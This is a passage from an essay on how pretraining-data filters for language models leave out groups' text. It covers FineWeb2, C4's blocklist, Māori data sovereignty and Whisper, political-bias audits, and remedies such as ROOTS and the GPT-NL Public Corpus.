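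The formula uses the median and standard deviation of each language's own scores. Slovak was not one of the nine languages, so its threshold of 0.667 presumably came from the formula, without anyone having to form an opinion about Slovak. FineWeb2's developers did decide to apply one procedure to more than a thousand languages without testing each. According to Šuppa and colleagues, the developers acknowledge this and ask users to review the filtering for the languages they care about. An investigation of motives should therefore examine that decision and what the alternatives would have required, rather than search for hostility to Slovak speakers.

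To show that a developer meant to exclude a group, an auditor needs evidence of what the people involved knew and wanted at the time. Messages from before the decision may contain it, and internal test results can establish whether anyone knew about the uneven effect before release. If the developer had tested an equally effective filter that kept more of the group's pages and rejected it without a good reason, that would be particularly telling. The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose would include waivers for particular sources, so an auditor could check whether the developer granted them to some sources and refused them to similar ones.

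How much any such evidence should change an auditor's mind depends on the ratio

P(evidence | intent) / P(evidence | no intent)

As an invented example, suppose that 90 per cent of filters meant to exclude a group produce a gap in retention rates, and that 60 per cent of other filters do too. Finding a gap would then multiply the odds that the developer intended the exclusion by only 1.5. Suppose also that, after learning about the gap, 30 per cent of developers who intend the exclusion reject an equally good alternative, compared with 3 per cent of those who don't. Finding that a developer rejected such an alternative would multiply the odds by 10.

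Data can be "cooked" in the strong sense without any intent to discriminate, because a developer can judge which writing is worth having without thinking about any group. An accusation of deliberate discrimination needs further evidence of intent. Equal retention rates wouldn't disprove such an accusation, since a developer could try to exclude a group with a blocklist that failed.

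## Is leaving text out always a wrong, and does adding more repair it?

Developers discard much text for reasons most people would accept. Some groups object more to having their text collected than to having it left out, so adding it to a corpus can wrong them rather than repair an omission.

### Good reasons to leave text out

Spam is the easiest case. Deleting the machine-generated network that Šuppa and colleagues found would silence no Slovak writer.

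Abuse is a harder case because a person wrote it. A model trained on threats and slurs is more likely to produce them, often about the same targets. Abuse also suppresses other writing. If a woman leaves a forum after months of threats, a filter audit can't count the posts she would have written. A developer who keeps every threat to equalise retention rates then trains the model on her harassers' posts without those replies. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text get worse at recognising it, but a developer can train a separate classifier on what the filter removes.

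Someone whose medical record leaks onto the web gains nothing from its inclusion in a corpus, and a model trained on it might repeat it. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a mainly Dutch and English collection from which software removes personal details. They checked 100 documents and found none that the software had missed, but with a sample that small, up to about 3 per cent of the documents could still contain personal details. They also turned Wikidata entries into Dutch sentences, leaving out private individuals who have no Wikipedia page. Wikipedia has far more pages about men than about women, so here too a justified exclusion probably skews the text towards men.

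The case for exclusion is strongest for sexual images and text that depict real people without their consent. Each copy can repeat the original harm, and a model trained on such images may help someone make new ones. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to captioned pictures, included links to child sexual abuse images. Representing every country fairly is not a reason to keep such images.

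Finally, some authors refuse to let their text be collected. When a newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the newspaper has chosen the omission. The corpus still lacks the newspaper's text, but an auditor would be wrong to count that as the developer's bias.

These reasons justify removing particular text, but a developer can cite one of them for a filter that also removes a lot of other text. C4's blocklist was meant to remove obscenity, but it also removed harmless pages that mention gay people, and the two readers in Stranisci and colleagues' study would have kept most of the flagged sentences. A developer who gives a good reason should also show that the filter mostly removes text the reason covers, and that a more precise filter would have cost too much.

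### Uncounted or miscounted

Being counted in institutional data can bring people money and legal protection, but it also makes them visible to institutions that may harm them. *Data Feminism* calls this the "paradox of exposure". Jungs de Almeida and colleagues give the example of California's gang databases, in which 87 per cent of the people are Black or Latinx. The police watch people more closely once they are listed, so few of those listed would want the database to be more complete.

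Kitchin describes a related dilemma for LGBTQ people, who can remain uncounted or be counted in ways that may be inaccurate. "Sex" on a survey might mean someone's body, their legal status or how they live. A person for whom these differ must choose between answering inaccurately and not answering. Kitchin adds that opponents of LGBTQ people can use the resulting data against them.

Filter audits have the same problem. To count how many pages by transgender authors a filter keeps, an auditor has to label some pages as theirs. Software would mislabel many, and harassers could use a list of the correct ones. An auditor could instead ask volunteers to supply their own pages and describe themselves in their own words, then publish only totals and delete the list. This is safer but less accurate, because the people with the most to fear are the least likely to volunteer.

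Counting may also help outsiders more than the people counted. Kitchin discusses projects that collect data about informal settlements in India. Residents gain something when officials can no longer ignore them, but he writes that outside organisations often gain more, because the data help them manage and exploit the area.

The same group can want to be counted for one purpose and left alone for another. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that New Zealand's 2018 census missed 16 per cent of the population and nearly a third of Māori. Statisticians filled the gaps from other government records. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used official vaccination figures on a data platform built for them to decide which neighbourhoods to visit. Yet many of the same tribes want strict limits on who can use recordings of their language.

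### Indigenous data sovereignty

Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. Their best-known statement is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Indigenous scholars and allies drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out the reasoning.

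Under the earlier FAIR principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that FAIR makes sharing easier while ignoring history and differences in power. It presents CARE as an addition to FAIR, and asks people who share data to consider who benefits.

Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data broadly, to include oral histories and clan knowledge but also information that governments and other institutions produce about Indigenous people and territories. If communities had full authority over all this data, a tribal council could presumably stop a developer from using a journalist's report on the council's corruption. A community has a much stronger claim to control recordings that elders entrusted to its archive than to control what other people publish about it.

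It can also be unclear who decides whether a text can be used. In The Spinoff, an interviewee named Shedlock says that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective, because many people hold it at once. On this view, a developer can't get consent for a tribal story from one willing speaker, and the group would be allowed to overrule a member who wants to publish. Annita Lucchesi's organisation keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues report that each time the US federal government wanted access, the organisation consulted the families, and they all said no.

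Data can be missing for the federal government but available to an Indigenous investigator, because a data holder can refuse one applicant and accept another. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of how technology researchers could help with the same crisis, describes a data holder called SBI that invites Indigenous-led advocates and investigators to apply for access. One participant in the study wanted "Indigenous data keepers" because the data are sacred.

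### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's far north, has applied these ideas to language technology. It has recorded Māori speakers since the early 1990s and wanted to transcribe the archive, which was slow to do by hand. In 2018 it ran a competition for people to record themselves speaking Māori, and The Spinoff reports that it received hundreds of hours of recordings within ten days. Te Hiku used recordings like these to build a transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice.

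Te Hiku Media doesn't release the recordings openly. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it calls itself a guardian of the data, not the owner, and says that any benefit must flow back to the people the data came from. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so open release would mainly help others. Companies have tried to buy the recordings, and *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, reports that Te Hiku turned them down. Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a contract that, as Kukutai explains, forbids surveillance, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora.

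*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total. Te Hiku's researchers objected that OpenAI had collected the Māori audio at all, whereas an auditor looking for underrepresented languages might have welcomed it and asked for more. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes the researchers' questions, including who gave developers the right to make something new from Indigenous data and then release it.

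In *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without the Māori recordings. Retraining would be expensive for such a small part of the data, and copies of the model already downloaded would be unaffected. Refusal works much better before collection than after. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Kukutai concludes that communities may be the best defence.

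Te Hiku's leaders connect the dispute to the loss of Māori land. "Data is the new land," its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A colleague expected companies to take the language and then charge Māori for products made from it. The argument continues in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), which reports that at a November workshop the technologist Amber Craig compared today's AI systems to the colonial Doctrine of Discovery.

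This position can be reconciled with Jones's complaint that large companies' tools pronounce Māori badly. The tools are unlikely to improve if companies can't use the recordings, but in Scoop (2024), Jones says the bigger problem is that no proficient speakers help to make them. A company could hire speakers and negotiate terms. In RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), Kirikowhai Mikaere, who presented tribal leaders' framework for AI, similarly says that Māori data sovereignty is "not about restriction".

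Scoop reports that Te Hiku's own tools are 92 per cent accurate. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers transcription, pronunciation feedback and speech synthesis together, but the tools show that a community can build useful technology from recordings it controls.

Withholding also has drawbacks for the community. Te Hiku Media admits that when people withhold knowledge from outsiders, they sometimes keep it from their own people too, and it then stops passing between generations. About 84 per cent of its tribes' members live outside the far north, so it put recordings online for them. If communities refuse to supply text, people who speak Māori to an ordinary chatbot may also get worse answers. Communities are entitled to accept worse answers, but individual speakers may disagree about whether withholding the text is worthwhile.

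### Complaints of political exclusion

Feminist and anti-racist audits begin from particular injustices, such as police violence or the neglect of Black English. Conservatives and religious people complain instead that their views are scarce in training text or that developers suppress them. Whether these views count as missing data depends on the definition. Jungs de Almeida and colleagues require that somebody demand the data. They concede that groups with other ideologies can use the concept, but they also call it fundamentally connected to social justice. The conservative and religious complaints qualify if a demand is enough, but if the demand must also serve social justice, people have to settle their politics before they can agree on what is missing.

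Powerlessness doesn't settle it either. Kitchin also counts the super-rich among the uncounted, because they move assets offshore to avoid scrutiny.

The most direct evidence for the complaint comes from *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), in which Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled the training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and used software to label each document's politics. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the models' positions on policy tended to match the majority position in the data. This supports the claim that conservative views are outweighed, but it doesn't show that a filter removed them, because the web text might have leaned left to begin with.

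Evidence about religion is thinner. A 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found that 14 of the 20 largest religious sites in C4 were Christian. Christian writing is therefore plentiful compared with that of other faiths, though the count can't show how much of it the filters removed. C4's blocklist surely removed some, since it drops any page containing the word "sex", whether the page is a sermon against premarital sex or a clinic's advice on contraception.

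Training after pretraining may matter more than filters. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers, and found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated people. No published audit appears to compare how often a pretraining filter keeps conservative and progressive pages.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should keep out. Its examples are of model outputs, such as pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The White House budget office issued instructions that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.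 Vendors have to supply documents such as model cards and give users a way to report biased answers. Neither the order nor the instructions require vendors to report what share of the text from each viewpoint their filters keep, so a vendor can comply without anyone learning whether its filters treat conservative writing differently.

### Could one audit serve both sides?

A filter audit works the same way for any two groups, so an auditor who suspects bias against conservatives can follow the same steps she would use to test for bias against speakers of a dialect.

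Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter keeps 60 per cent of articles and 20 per cent of comment threads, whatever their politics. Articles make up three-quarters of the progressive pages in the pool and half of the conservative ones. The filter then keeps

progressive: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent

conservative: 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 20 = 40 per cent

The whole gap comes from the filter's preference for articles. A conservative could reply that this preference still removes a fifth of the share her side would otherwise keep. Home inspectors and speakers of African American Language could say the same about their web pages. An auditor who accepts the argument from one group has to accept it from the others or explain what makes them different.

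Unlike dialect audits, political audits have to account for factual accuracy. In some periods, one side may make more false claims on a given subject, and a filter for accuracy would then keep fewer of that side's pages even though it doesn't select for political values. The auditor would need people of different politics to check samples for factual errors, and would have to compare pages that are equally accurate. Labeling pages is also hard, since much religious and political writing doesn't fit on a line from left to right.

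A common audit would establish the size and cause of each gap, but not which gap to fix first. People reasonably give more weight to a loss if it leaves someone without a working service or if other sources don't supply the missing material, and finding that out requires studying users and the rest of the corpus.

### What the remedies have achieved

The easiest remedy is for developers to release their filters along with the removal rate for each group. Outsiders could measure the effects of C4's blocklist only because the corpus is public both with and without the blocklist applied. Published rates make errors easier to find, and critics of any political view can use them, but they don't restore the removed text.

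Adding sources chosen with communities goes further. For ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, the BigScience project gathered 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its participants chose and documented the sources of 62 per cent of the text. The rest came from a web crawl, which they filtered with help from native speakers. Any three people fluent in a language could add it to the project if they agreed to find sources and guide the processing.

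The rule gave speakers real influence, but it also made a language's inclusion depend on volunteers. German, Japanese and Russian were not chosen, even though they have very large numbers of speakers online. Choosing sources together doesn't end exclusion, but it makes the reason for a gap easier to find.

Added text may also differ from what a filter removed. If a filter discards 1,000 forum posts by teenagers and a developer adds 1,000 school essays, this restores the teenagers' share of the pages, but their conversations are still missing. Adding song lyrics to make up for lost African American Language could make the existing caricature worse. Variety within a language matters too. In the Waikato Herald, Keegan, a researcher working on a Māori voice model, argues for tools that speak different dialects, because a single standard form loses much of the language's richness.

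A third approach is to state openly what a corpus leaves out. Van Oort and colleagues built the GPT-NL Public Corpus for a government-funded Dutch model. They leave out Reddit and nearly all of Common Crawl, partly because unfiltered web text can be full of discriminatory and outdated opinions and because its legal status is unclear. They accept only text that is in the public domain, has a very permissive licence or comes with the copyright holder's permission.

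Their counts show what makes up the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens:

| Source | Billion tokens | Per cent of the Dutch text |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councils | 14.1 | 39 |
| Parliament, courts and other government documents | 9.0 | 25 |
| YouTube transcripts, machine-translated into Dutch | 6.2 | 17 |
| Archives and the national library | 4.1 | 11 |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4 |
| Web pages | 0.04 | 0.1 |
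| Other | 1.7 | 5 |

Almost two-thirds of the text comes from the five largest government collections, so the typical writer is probably a civil servant, a judge or a councillor. The transcripts were included partly to vary the authors, but the speakers were talking in English or Spanish. Dutch teenagers joking with one another hardly appear. Wikipedia is left out because its licence might require a model trained on it to carry the same terms. The corpus has little recent information about the world, and it excludes languages such as Turkish and Arabic that many people in the Netherlands speak.

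Leaving out web text also doesn't remove prejudice. The digitised archive texts are at least 100 years old, and van Oort and colleagues say the archives contain a lot of harmful content, which they kept for its value as Dutch history. They hope their selection reduces bias overall, but they report no test of this. A model trained on more century-old newspapers and fewer forums could well have different prejudices rather than weaker ones.

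They took the unusual care of reading examples near the cut-offs before filtering each collection, because a language filter may score dialects as "less Dutch", and they adjusted the thresholds accordingly. They also publish a risk rating for each collection.

The model also trains on about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, but the team will release only descriptions of them, so outsiders can read about 59 per cent of the Dutch training text. That is far more than most commercial developers allow, and readers who disagree with the selection can make their own. The team separately published a wider collection of openly licensed web pages with 2.8 billion Dutch tokens, about 70 times as many as in the strict version.
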